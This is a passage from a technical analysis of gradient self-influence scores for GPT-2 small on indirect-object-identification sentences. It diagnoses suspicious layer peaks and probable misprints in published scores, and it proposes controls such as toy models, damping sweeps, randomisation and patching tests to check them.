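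| 3 | 0.104 | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.137 | 0.132 |
| 4 | 0.132 | **1.505** | **1.417** | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.142 | 0.129 | 0.111 | 0.128 | 0.129 | 0.111 |
| 6 | 0.161 | 0.158 | 0.163 | 0.125 | 0.158 | 0.163 |
| 7 | 0.154 | 0.157 | 0.140 | 0.154 | 0.157 | 0.140 |
| 8 | 0.155 | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.181 | 0.191 | 0.170 |
| 9 | 0.212 | 0.197 | 0.199 | 0.152 | 0.197 | 0.199 |
| 10 | 0.240 | 0.316 | 0.319 | 0.240 | 0.349 | 0.351 |
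| 11 | 0.472 | 0.451 | 0.448 | 0.472 | 0.451 | 0.448 |

Under EAP, the score in the Danielle sentence jumps from 0.098 in layer 3 to 1.505 in layer 4, then drops to 0.129. Under EAP-IG, the peak is in layer 2, and layer 4 does not stand out. The Anthony sentence also peaks in layer 4 under EAP and layer 2 under EAP-IG. EAP-IG-KL gives exactly the same scores as EAP-IG in layers 2 and 4 for all three sentences, so it has the layer 2 peak too.

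All the other tokens follow the same pattern. In the Danielle sentence, EAP's scores in layer 4 range from 1.424 for the full stop to 1.714 for "to", and EAP-IG's scores in layer 2 range from 2.380 to 2.860 for the same two tokens.

It is easy to invent an explanation from one method's scores that another method's scores would contradict. With EAP, "gave" has the second-highest score in layer 4, so the model might work out there who is giving something to whom. With EAP-IG, "gave" has the second-highest score in layer 2, and the same argument would put this step in that layer. The model and the sentence are the same in both cases, and changing the attribution method can't change where the model performs the step.

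The peaks also conflict with Zhang and colleagues' description of EAP-IG as the more balanced method. In the Danielle sentence, a single layer accounts for 50% of the total score for "the" under EAP-IG, compared with 35% under EAP.

Some of the published numbers are probably misprints. The first "Andrew" has an EAP score of 1456 in layer 4, which should evidently be 1.456. "Danielle" has EAP scores of 0.163 in layer 0 and 0.047 in layer 1, which both look ten times too small. In layer 1, every other token in the sentence scores between 0.47 and 0.57. In layer 0, the first name has the highest score in the other two sentences, and EAP-IG gives "Danielle" the highest score in this one. If these two scores were correct, the first name would matter least in the early layers, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues concluded from "Christina".

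### Dividing one method's scores by the other's

A peak that affects every token could be a layer factor, meaning a multiplier that all tokens in a layer share. Suppose the score of token t in layer l under method m is

$$I_m(t, l) = f_m(l)\, w(t, l)$$

where f is the layer factor and w is the part that depends on the token. If two methods agree on w, dividing one score by the other leaves only the ratio of their layer factors, which is the same for every token. Here are the results for some of the tokens in the Danielle sentence:

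| Token | Layer 2, EAP | Layer 2, EAP-IG | EAP-IG ÷ EAP | Layer 4, EAP | Layer 4, EAP-IG | EAP ÷ EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danielle | 0.053 | 2.399 | 45.3 | 1.456 | 0.123 | 11.8 |
| Andrew | 0.053 | 2.412 | 45.5 | 1.456 | 0.124 | 11.7 |
| comma | 0.055 | 2.505 | 45.5 | 1.507 | 0.131 | 11.5 |
| office | 0.055 | 2.517 | 45.8 | 1.522 | 0.134 | 11.4 |
| a | 0.057 | 2.594 | 45.5 | 1.559 | 0.139 | 11.2 |
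| gave | 0.061 | 2.752 | 45.1 | 1.623 | 0.135 | 12.0 |
| to | 0.064 | 2.860 | 44.7 | 1.714 | 0.152 | 11.3 |

In layer 2, the ratio is between 44.7 and 45.8 for every token in the sentence. Rounding the EAP scores to three decimals can shift each ratio by about 0.4, which accounts for most of this spread. In layer 4, the ratio ranges from 11.2 to 12.0, a spread of about 7%. This is too large to come from rounding, so a small part of the difference between the methods depends on the token.

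The peak multiplies the scores instead of adding a fixed amount to them. In layer 2, "to" scores 0.012 more than the full stop under EAP and 0.480 more under EAP-IG. If EAP-IG added about 2.3 to every score, the gap would still be 0.012.

The Anthony sentence gives almost the same ratio in layer 2 and a slightly higher one in layer 4. These are the ranges over all tokens in each sentence:

| Sentence | Layer 2, EAP | Layer 2, EAP-IG | EAP-IG ÷ EAP | Layer 4, EAP | Layer 4, EAP-IG | EAP ÷ EAP-IG |
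|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina | 0.052–0.062 | 0.110–0.135 | 2.1–2.2 | 0.120–0.141 | 0.120–0.141 | 1 |
| Danielle | 0.052–0.064 | 2.380–2.860 | 44.7–45.8 | 1.424–1.714 | 0.123–0.152 | 11.2–12.0 |
| Anthony | 0.049–0.061 | 2.223–2.722 | 44.6–45.6 | 1.331–1.605 | 0.099–0.125 | 12.6–13.5 |

Scores from the same method also differ between sentences. Seven tokens occur in both the Christina and the Danielle sentence, including "Then", "gave" and the full stop. In the Danielle sentence, their layer 2 scores are 20 to 22 times higher under EAP-IG, and their layer 4 scores are 11 to 12 times higher under EAP.

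A layer factor doesn't explain every difference between the methods. In layer 1 of the Danielle sentence, EAP's score is 1.9 times EAP-IG's for "Then" but 3.1 times for "the". (I leave out "Danielle" because of the probable misprint.) No single multiplier turns one set of scores into the other, so in that layer the methods differ in which tokens they score high.

### Repeated words with matching scores

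Five words each appear twice in the same published list: "Amy" in the Christina sentence, "Andrew" and "a" in the Danielle sentence, and "Jose" and "to" in the Anthony sentence. Across twelve layers and three methods, that makes 180 pairs of scores, of which 178 match to three decimals. The two exceptions are EAP scores for "Andrew", one being the misprinted 1456 and the other a small difference in layer 1 (0.480 and 0.489) that could also be a misprint.

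The match is most surprising for "to". The first "to" in the Anthony sentence follows "decided", while the second is the last token, where the model has to produce "Anthony". The heads that copy the name operate at the second "to", yet the scores of the two tokens match in every layer under every method.

If Zhang and colleagues had scored each token at its own position in the sentence, repeated tokens should have received different scores. The two occurrences of "to" have different position embeddings and different words before them. The words after a token also matter, because the gradients in an influence score carry information from later tokens, according to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. In the Danielle sentence, for example, the first "a" comes before "lot" and the second before "computer".

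The program probably either ran each word on its own, outside the sentence, or scored the words in context but stored the results by spelling, so that the second "Andrew" overwrote the first. The published scores are not enough to tell which. Words that occur in both the Danielle and the Anthony sentence score 4–7% higher in the Danielle sentence at EAP-IG's layer 2 peak, so the program can't have scored each word alone with the same weights and Hessian every time. But it could have scored words alone with a circuit or Hessian that depended on the sentence.

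Either way, the scores can't show what the model does at a particular position. This is a serious limitation for IOI, because the model finds the answer by detecting that one name occurs twice, and the second occurrence has a different role from the first.

### What could raise a whole layer

A useful first experiment is to recompute the scores as g·g, without the inverse Hessian, using the same weights. If the peak disappears, it came from the Hessian or from how the program inverted it. If the peak remains, the gradients are large in that layer.

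The scaling error in the printed algorithm is a plausible cause of a peak, since it can multiply all the scores in a layer by the same number. It arises only where the Hessian's norm exceeds 1, so two circuits whose norms in some layer were 0.99 and 1.01 could get very different scores there. However, the algorithm uses one fixed scaling factor, which should inflate every affected layer equally. The peak in layer 2 is 45 times EAP's score, or about 21 times the score in the Christina sentence, while the peak in layer 4 is only 11 to 13 times the comparison score. A scaling error could explain both peaks only if the factor varied between layers or the program stopped the series too early. Printing the norm and the scaling factor for each layer would show whether the error caused the peaks.

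The Hessian could also be nearly singular, meaning that its curvature is close to zero in some direction. Suppose a layer has two parameters, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01. A token with gradient (1, 0.1) scores 1 + 0.01/0.01 = 2, and a token with gradient (1, 0.3) scores 1 + 0.09/0.01 = 10. Without the second parameter, both would score 1, so the flat direction multiplies one score by 2 and the other by 10. To raise every score about 45-fold, as in layer 2, a flat direction would have to multiply the scores of "Danielle", "to" and the full stop by almost exactly the same factor. That could happen if their gradients were very similar, but a scaling error is a simpler explanation.

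Damping can help show whether directions with low curvature cause a peak. Adding 0.1 to both curvatures lowers the second token's score from 10 to 1.7, while the part of the score that comes from the first parameter falls by only 9%. If a little damping flattens the peak but hardly changes the other layers, low-curvature directions are probably the cause.

#### The weights in the circuit

The attribution method determines which weights enter the calculation, so a different circuit could produce a different peak. EAP's published circuit has no head or MLP in layer 2 at 100, 200 or 300 edges, yet EAP has layer 2 scores for all three sentences. So either Zhang and colleagues used at least 400 edges for these scores, or the program included weights from outside the circuit.

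In the published circuits with 400, 500 and 1,000 edges, EAP keeps only the MLP from layer 2. EAP-IG keeps the MLP and one attention head, plus a second head at 1,000 edges. EAP-IG-KL keeps the same parts of layer 2 as EAP-IG, which fits with their identical scores there. The extra heads may cause the peak, which one could check by removing them from the calculation and scoring the layer again.

If each method had used one circuit for all three sentences, the layers in which the three methods give identical scores should be the same for every sentence. These are layers 4, 7, 10 and 11 for the Christina sentence, but layers 5, 6 and 7 for the Danielle and Anthony sentences. Zhang and colleagues may have used different circuits for the Christina sentence, perhaps with a different number of edges. If so, the absence of a peak there might have nothing to do with the sentence.

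#### Very large activations

Language models often have a few activations that are far larger than the rest, and large activations can produce large gradients. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that these activations appear abruptly, in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 of LLaMA2-13B. The two peaks in GPT-2 also happen to be in layers 2 and 4. According to *House of Cards* (2024), such activations occur at the first position in some models, whatever the input, and at delimiter tokens in others.

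If Zhang and colleagues scored each word alone, every word was at the first position. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) notes that GPT-2 doesn't use a special token to mark the beginning of a text. In the models studied in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the vector at the first position points in almost the same direction for every input once the large activations have appeared. If GPT-2 small behaves similarly, this could explain why its tokens have such similar scores from layer 2 on. In the Christina sentence under EAP, the highest score is 3.5 times the lowest in layer 0, but at most 1.4 times from layer 2 on.

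Large activations are a less convincing explanation for a peak in a single layer. In LLaMA2-7B they stay nearly constant from layer 2 to layer 30. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the residual connection, which carries them through the middle layers without those layers creating new ones. One would therefore expect high scores across many layers. Layer normalisation also shrinks the activations before the next head or MLP receives them. In Llama and Qwen models, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that normalisation turns them into sparse, nearly constant vectors. A peak could still occur in the layer whose MLP creates the large activations, but that layer would be the same for EAP and EAP-IG unless their circuits kept different weights.

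Activations are easy to measure directly. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) records the residual stream after each layer and measures the length of the longest token vector and the size of the largest coordinate. In one model with about a billion parameters, the largest coordinate was 17,536, at the first token in layer 8. In a version of that model with gated attention, it was 378. For self-influence, one should also record the vectors that enter each weight matrix, because the gradient depends on them.

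#### Computation that really happens in that layer

The model might also do more of the task in one layer than in others. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the IOI circuit into stages. By the end of layer 4, the model has finished copying information about each token to the token after it. By the end of layer 6, the second occurrence of the repeated name has received information about where the first one was. By the end of layer 8, the last position has received the information it needs to avoid predicting that name.

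EAP's peak in layer 4 seems to fit the end of the first stage. But EAP-IG has no peak there, and neither method has one in the Christina sentence, which poses the same task. If the peak reflected a step in solving the task, it should also be stronger for the tokens involved than for the full stop. Intervening on the layer would test more directly whether the model depends on it.

### How gradient energy varies between layers

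Ran and colleagues measured how g·g is usually spread across a model's layers. They call the squared length of the loss gradient for a set of weights its gradient energy, and they calculated each layer's share of the total on ordinary web text. The models were from the Pythia and OLMo families and ranged from 14 million to 32 billion parameters.

The largest peak was at the output matrix, which turns the final vector into scores for the next word. In OLMo-32B, this matrix had up to 27.8 times the energy of the average transformer layer. Each layer inside the model contributed only a few percent of the total.

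Ran and colleagues explain the growth of this peak with model depth by assuming that the error signal shrinks as it travels back from the output. If its expected squared length falls by at least a factor of κ² per layer, with κ below 1, then a model with L layers satisfies

$$\frac{\text{energy of the output matrix}}{\text{average energy of a layer}} \;\geq\; \frac{C_h}{C_x} \cdot \frac{L\,(1-\kappa^2)}{\|W\|^2\,(1-\kappa^{2L})}$$

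Here C_h is a lower bound on the squared length of the final vector, C_x is an upper bound on the squared length of the vectors in all layers, and ‖W‖ is the most that the output matrix can stretch a vector. With κ = 0.9, the part that depends on depth is 2.5 for 12 layers and 12.2 for 64 layers. The bound applies to the average layer, so an individual layer inside the model can still have a peak.

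The peaks in GPT-2 look quite different. Under EAP-IG, the layer 2 score of "the" in the Danielle sentence is 11 times its average score in the other eleven layers. This can't be the output peak that Ran and colleagues found, because the twelve layers in SICAF don't include the output matrix. But their measurements don't prove that the GPT-2 peak is an error, because they didn't test GPT-2 and they measured all the weights in each layer without an inverse Hessian. They avoided the inverse Hessian partly because they had found Hessian corrections unstable in deep transformers.

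Measuring gradient energy in GPT-2 small itself would give a better comparison. The choice between the original model and Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned version might not matter much, because when Ran and colleagues compared three models before and after fine-tuning on three tasks, the energy profiles nearly overlapped.

### Comparing tokens without the layer factor

To compare tokens, one can remove the layer factor as follows:

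1. For each sentence, method and layer, find the median score, counting repeated words once.
2. Divide every score in that layer by the median.
3. Compare the tokens within the layer.
4. Check whether another attribution method gives the same pattern.

The median works better than the mean because a single extreme score hardly affects it. The misprinted 1456 would raise the layer 4 mean for the Danielle sentence from about 1.5 to about 78.

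These are some of the scores in the Danielle sentence after dividing by the median:

| Token | Layer 2, EAP | Layer 2, EAP-IG | Layer 4, EAP | Layer 4, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danielle | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Andrew | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| comma | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| gave | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| to | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

The peaks are gone, and the two methods now largely agree. The main exception is "gave" in layer 4, which is 6% above the median under EAP but only 1% above it under EAP-IG. Anyone claiming that the model processes the verb in layer 4 would have to base that claim on a difference of this size.

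Dividing by the median would also remove a real change that affected all tokens equally. The medians are therefore worth keeping as a separate profile of the layers, and any peaks in it are worth investigating with the tests above. That profile describes the layer and the circuit, so it can't support a claim about a particular word.

We can learn little about how the model solves the task from what remains after the division. The right answer, "Danielle", and the wrong one, "Andrew", have almost the same self-influence scores in both peak layers. To complete the Anthony sentence, the model has to tell "Anthony" from "Jose", but their scores are 0.90 and 0.91 in layer 4 under EAP, and 0.89 and 0.91 in layer 2 under EAP-IG.

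## Controls that test the score itself

A self-influence score depends on a loss, a circuit, a curvature matrix and a way to invert that matrix. A mistake in any of these can look like a finding about the model, so the score needs its own tests before anyone uses it to judge an attribution method.

| Control | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with a known answer | The exact score in every layer | The code has an error, probably in the scaling, the sign or the inverse |
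| Same word in two positions | Two different scores | The program is not scoring positions |
| Same word in two contexts | A different score, relative to other words, when the task changes | The score describes the word, whatever the task |
| Random circuit with as many heads and MLPs in each layer | A different layer profile | The profile comes from the layers, whichever parts the method selects |
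| Sweep over damping and series length | The same ranking and peaks over a wide range | The settings produce the pattern |
| Randomised weights | A clearly different ranking of tokens | The score may depend mostly on the input or the architecture |

### What the algebra requires

If all items share one Hessian H and H is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive), then its inverse is positive definite too. The score gᵀH⁻¹g is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if the gradient g is zero. A negative score indicates negative curvature, a failed inversion or a minus sign in the definition, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' formula.

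There is also a limit on the influence between two different items. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, write influence as an ordinary dot product of the transformed gradients H^(−1/2)g. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

$$|I(a,b)| \;\leq\; \sqrt{I(a,a)\; I(b,b)}$$

The influence between two tokens is at most the geometric mean of their self-influences. If two tokens have self-influence scores of 1 and 9, neither can influence the other by more than 3.

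This bound can reveal that a program uses a different Hessian for each token. Suppose two tokens both have a gradient of 2, but the program uses H = 4 for the first and H = 1 for the second. Their self-influences are 1 and 4, so the influence between them should be at most 2. Computed with the second Hessian, it is 4. The two self-influences are on different scales, so comparing them is meaningless. This could happen in SICAF, whose algorithm computes the Hessian from the sample being scored.

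A correct program can fail a stricter check, which requires that nothing influence an item more than the item itself does. For example, if two items have gradients (1, 0) and (3, 1) and H is the identity matrix, the first item's self-influence is 1, but the influence between the two items is 3. The bound still holds, because the second item's self-influence is 10 and the square root of the product of the two self-influences is √10, or about 3.16.

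The check becomes valid after cosine normalisation, which divides each influence by the geometric mean of the two items' self-influences. In the example, the influence between the items becomes 3/3.16 = 0.95, and each item's influence on itself becomes 1. No influence can exceed 1, so every item is its own strongest influence, or ties with items whose transformed gradients point in the same direction.

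All these checks miss errors that leave the inverse positive definite. If the program omits the scaling factor c everywhere, every influence grows by the same factor and the bound still holds. Catching this error requires a model whose correct influences are known.

### A small model with a known answer

Suppose a model has one weight in each of two layers and outputs w₂w₁x. Let x = 1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, with a target of 5 and the squared loss used earlier. The output is 3, so the error is −2.

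| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −6 | −2 |
| Gauss–Newton curvature | 9 | 1 |
| Correct score | 4 | 4 |
| Score from the algorithm as printed, with c = 0.1 | 40 | 4 |

The correct profile is flat. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues printed omits the factor c. This omission inflates only layer 1, where the curvature exceeds 1, and creates a tenfold peak.

Another small model can be used to check whether the formula predicts the effect of retraining. Suppose the model outputs the same number w for all 100 of its training examples, and the target is 0 for 99 of them and 4 for the other. Training gives w = 0.04. The example with target 4 has a gradient of −3.96, the curvature is 1, and the self-influence is 15.68. The formula predicts that training without this example would raise its loss by 15.68/100, or 0.157. Retraining without it gives w = 0, and its loss rises by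 0.159.

With only four examples, three at 0 and one at 4, the predicted rise is 2.25 and the actual rise is 3.5. The formula assumes a small change to the training set, but removing one of four examples is a large change. A correct program could therefore fail this control if the training set is too small.

### The same word in two positions and two contexts

The first control is to run a whole sentence with a repeated word and score each occurrence at its own position. If the scores match in layer after layer, as they did in the GPT-2 study, the program isn't scoring positions.

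Because of the causal mask, some scores should match exactly. Suppose the loss for "Mary" covers only the model's prediction of that word. Then "Mary" must get the same score in "When Mary and John got to the office" and "When Mary and Tom missed the train", provided the circuit and the Hessian stay fixed. Any difference would mean that later words are affecting the score. The scores need not match if the loss is for the final answer.

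The second control compares a sentence that requires the task with a similar one that doesn't. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) did this in GPT-2 small with IOI prompts and matched prompts in which no name repeats. It counted how often each component appeared among those feeding into three connections of the hand-traced IOI circuit. In layers 2 to 6, circuit components appeared 30–70 percentage points less often in the matched prompts. For other components, the drop was at most 19 points. Layer 0 components appeared about as often in both sets of prompts, whether or not they belonged to the circuit, and the paper suggests that they act like a bias term, contributing to every prompt.

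The high layer 0 score of "Christina" may not show that the model is identifying names for the task, because the score might be just as high in a sentence where the model has no recipient to find.

Gradient self-influence scores need adjusting before comparing an IOI sentence with one in which no name repeats, because the model is less certain of the answer in the second sentence. Suppose it splits its probability 90–10 between the two names in the IOI sentence and 50–50 in the other. The squared length of the error signal at the output then rises from 0.02 to 0.5, which could raise all the scores together. Dividing each score by its layer's median before comparing the sentences removes any such shared increase.

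### Random circuits of the same shape

If a layer profile reflects the parts that an attribution method selected, a random selection should give a different profile. The random circuit needs the same number of heads and the same number of MLPs in each layer as the real one. Matching only the number of nodes is not enough, because an MLP has far more parameters than a head.

EAP-IG-KL's 100-edge circuit suits this control well because in seven layers it contains heads but no MLP. In layer 7, for example, it has heads 1, 3 and 9, which is one of 220 ways to choose three heads out of twelve. The control can't test layers 1 and 4, where the circuit has only the MLP, because each layer has just one MLP and a matched random choice would always pick it.

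Larger circuits make this problem worse. The published EAP circuits with 400, 500 and 1,000 edges contain the MLPs of all twelve layers, so any matched random circuit would share most of its parameters with them. Their profiles would then be similar almost by default. Scoring only the heads avoids this overlap.

If the real circuit is no different from 99 randomly drawn circuits, it has a 1% chance of scoring higher than all of them in a layer chosen beforehand. Across twelve layers, the chance that this happens at least once is about 11% if the layers are independent. It is therefore important to choose the layer before looking at the scores, or to require a larger difference.

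If the self-influence profiles of the selected parts and random parts match, self-influence can't be used to distinguish them, but the attribution method may still have selected the right parts.

### Damping and series length

If the Hessian is positive definite, more damping can only lower a self-influence score, because it increases every eigenvalue that the formula divides by. A score that rises with damping therefore indicates negative curvature or a bug. For example, with a gradient of −8 and a curvature of −4, the score is −64 when the damping constant λ is 3 and +64 when λ is 5.

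Even in a correct program, damping can make a flat profile uneven, as it does in the two-layer model above:

| λ | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 1 ÷ layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 2.00 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.89 | 0.36 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 8.3 |

As λ grows, the ratio approaches 9, the ratio of the two plain scores, g·g. Trying values of λ across several powers of ten shows whether a peak or ranking depends on that choice. The result is trustworthy only if it persists over most of the reasonable range.

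For each λ, one can double the number of terms in the series until the scores change by less than, say, 1%. If c is small enough to keep all the scaled eigenvalues between 0 and 1, each added term can only raise a score, so a falling score indicates an error or random sampling noise.

A sweep can show that a result depends on λ, but not which λ is right. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attributions are meaningful only relative to their assumptions, and propose a checklist for reporting those assumptions. For gradient self-influence, such a checklist should include the loss, the data used for the Hessian, λ, c and the number of terms.

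### Randomised weights and labels

A model's weights contain what it learned in training, so replacing them with random numbers should change an explanation of its behaviour. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways on image classifiers. In cascading randomisation, they reinitialised the top layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input. In independent randomisation, they reinitialised one layer at a time and left the others intact. After each step they compared the new attribution map with the original.

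They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new model until it got more than 95% of them right, which it could do only by memorising. They then compared its maps with those of a model trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together. The maps from the two failing methods barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights.

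The result for integrated gradients and gradient × input depended on how the old and new scores were compared. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. But when the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation between old and new fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the image can remain visible even when the gradient is noise.

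Self-influence scores have no informative sign, so the choice of measure matters more. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of an image classifier with built-in explanations, the cosine similarity between the maps was still 0.963 after full randomisation. But their rank correlation was negative, and the overlap between their top 10% of image patches had fallen to 0.109, about chance level. Cosine similarity is misleading here because any two lists of positive, fairly even numbers point in similar directions.

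The scores in the GPT-2 study are even more uniform. Randomly shuffling EAP's layer 2 scores among the words of the Danielle sentence would give a list with a cosine similarity of about 0.997 to the original, and no rearrangement could bring it below 0.99. Rank correlation across tokens within each layer is a better measure for self-influence.

The label test could also work for IOI. One copy of GPT-2 would learn to complete each sentence with the right name, and another would memorise a random name for each. If both copies had the same profiles, the profiles would not reflect the rule that only the first copy learned.

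### Can a faithful method fail the weight test?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that changing the weights should change an explanation. But they argue that a method's scores can stay similar for reasons other than insensitivity to the weights. Guided Backpropagation also did poorly in their randomisation tests, but it clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients when they blurred the image regions each method rated highest and measured the effect on the model's output.

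They give three reasons for this conflict. The first is that noise does well in randomisation tests. Two maps of random noise have almost nothing in common, so they get nearly the best possible result on SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps gradient methods pass.

Another reason is that randomising a layer may not change the model much. In ResNet-34, an image classifier, skip connections carry the signal past each block of layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised a late layer, the outputs remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful explanation should then stay similar too.

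Large activations also tend to remain important when the weights above them are random. Suppose two groups have the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times larger, and together these larger activations contribute positively to the next neuron. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the smaller activations then have only about a 3% chance of contributing more.

The last two objections both apply to self-influence in a transformer. The residual stream is a skip connection. Randomising the layers above a linear layer changes only the error signal in a token's g·g, because the other factor, the activation, comes from the layers below. If one token's squared activation is 100 times another's, the first token keeps the higher score unless its squared error signal falls below a hundredth of the other's. With the K-FAC approximation to the Hessian, the activation's factor in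 the score also depends only on the layers below.

Randomising from the bottom up would also change the activations. Binder and colleagues suggest that it might behave differently because it removes the strongly activated features. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights matter. By that standard, a rank correlation of 0.1 after randomisation is no better than one of 0.4.

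Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, instead blame the tasks. An MNIST image contains only the digit, so a map from a random model may highlight the digit just as a good map does. They added shapes to the images and trained one model to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each model, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random model. It passed the test on these tasks, as plain gradients did, and Yona and Greenfeld worry that the test is too weak to separate methods.

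A similar design for self-influence could give the same sentences to two copies of GPT-2, one trained to output the recipient and the other to output the place. After adjusting for the layer medians, the scores of the names and of "restaurant" should then differ between the copies.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), two of whom are among the critics, tried to repair the randomisation test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version reduces the effect of noise by sampling. Another replaces similarity measures with a check of whether the explanation becomes more complex after full randomisation. If complexity means how evenly the scores are spread, the second version may not suit the GPT-2 scores, which are already nearly even from layer 2 on.

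Researchers still use the original test, with some changes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares maps by rank correlation and leaves out SSIM because of the criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the test's published shortcomings and uses it as a complementary diagnostic.

### Training examples of the same class

Some tests of methods that trace a prediction back to training data have answers that anyone can check. Hanawa and colleagues proposed two such tests. One, the identical-class test, requires the training example that the method ranks as most relevant to belong to the class the model predicted. If the model classifies an image as a cat, the top-ranked training image should also be a cat.

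The identical-subclass test uses a model trained to distinguish only two large classes, formed by merging the original classes at random. Cats and frogs might both belong to class A. When the model correctly assigns a cat to class A, the highest-ranked training image should still be a cat.

They ran these tests and the weight randomisation test on image, text and tabular data. These are the average success rates of the gradient methods most relevant to self-influence:

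| Method | Randomised weights | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Passed | 37% | 31% |
| Influence function, cosine-normalised | Passed | 78% | 66% |
| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 70% | 40% |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75% |

All four methods depend on the weights, but they differ greatly in how often they find an example of the right class. Without normalisation, a few training examples with very large gradients ranked highest for many test images, whatever the images' class. The same problem appeared in the earlier example, where the item with gradient (3, 1) had more influence on the other item than the other item had on itself.

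The cosine does well partly because examples of the same class have similar errors at the output. The error signal is negative for the correct class and positive for all others, so the cosine between the error signals of two examples of the same class can't be negative. It can be negative for examples of different classes, as with the error signals from the earlier three-word vocabulary, (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2, −0.9), whose cosine is −0.6.

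Hanawa and colleagues present both tests as checks of whether an explanation is plausible to users. A method that fails might still be faithful, because an unusual image of a dog could really have had the largest effect on how the model classifies a cat.

Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024), in *DualView*, use a test that comes closer to measuring faithfulness. They add a fixed mark to some training images of one class, so that the model learns to associate the mark with the class. They then put the mark on test images from other classes and keep those that the model wrongly assigns to the marked class. The top-ranked training example for each of these should be one of the marked images, which would happen only 3% of the time with a random ranking.

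The 1,000 sentences used to fine-tune GPT-2 would allow similar tests. For a new sentence with the answer "Mary", the fine-tuning sentence with the highest normalised influence should usually have that answer too. One could also add an unusual word to some of the "Mary" sentences and look for new sentences in which that word makes the model wrongly answer "Mary". These tests would check the gradients and the inverse Hessian used to compute the self-influence scores, but they would not show whether EAP had selected the right edges.

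## Testing the attribution method by intervention

Testing whether a method has selected the right edges requires changing the model and measuring the effect on its output. Self-influence could help in two ways, each of which must be tested separately. High-scoring tokens and layers might be the ones that affect the output most when patched, or a circuit's layer profile might predict how faithful the circuit is.

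### Comparing scores with patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, provide a model for the first experiment, although they tested attribution scores, not self-influence. They took 100 pairs of IOI sentences, used activation patching to measure how much each part of the model affected the logit difference, and correlated these effects with the scores from two faster methods. For self-influence, the steps would be:

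1. Run each clean sentence and its corrupted version, and store the output of every head and MLP at every position.
2. Compute the self-influence of each position in each layer.
3. For each position and layer, replace the outputs of the scored heads and MLPs with their corrupted values, recompute the later layers, and record the change in logit difference.
4. Within each layer, calculate the rank correlation between the tokens' scores and the sizes of these changes.
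5. Across layers, correlate the median scores with the effect of patching the whole layer.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with g·g and with random scores, to see whether the inverse Hessian adds anything.

Step 3 takes 14 × 12 = 168 runs for a 14-token sentence, or 16,800 runs for 100 such sentences. Steps 4 and 5 are separate because a single correlation over all tokens and layers would mostly reflect the layer factor. With only twelve layers, the correlation in step 5 has to exceed about 0.59 to have less than a 5% probability of arising by chance.

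Hanna and colleagues corrupt the sentence "When Mary and John got to the office, John gave a letter to" by changing only the second "John". Because of the causal mask, the nine tokens before it have the same activations in both runs, so patching them has no effect. The experiment would then give "Mary" an effect of zero in every layer, however much the model relies on it. Swapping the two names wherever they occur avoids this, because the activations then differ from the first name onward.

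The last layer, layer 11, provides a check with a known answer. GPT-2 predicts the next word from the vector at the final position, so what layer 11 adds at earlier positions can't affect the prediction. In the Christina sentence, "Christina" has an EAP score of 0.431 in layer 11 and only 0.052 in layer 2. If the scores measured the effect of what each layer adds at that position, layer 2 should have the higher score, since only its output can have any effect. However, "Christina" can still affect the prediction through layer 11, because heads at the final position read a key and a value from it. (The key determines how much attention the token gets, and the value is what the head copies.) A fair test should therefore patch the keys and values too.

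### What the peaks predict

Wang and colleagues found their 26 IOI heads by patching. They are spread over the layers as follows:

| What the heads do | Number | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that a name has occurred before | 3 | 0 and 3 |
| Copy information about each token to the next position | 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Use that information to detect the repeated name | 4 | 5 and 6 |
| Steer attention away from the repeated name | 4 | 7 and 8 |
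| Copy the remaining name to the output | 3 | 9 and 10 |
| Copy it when the usual heads are missing | 8 | 9 to 11 |
| Lower the logit of the remaining name | 2 | 10 and 11 |

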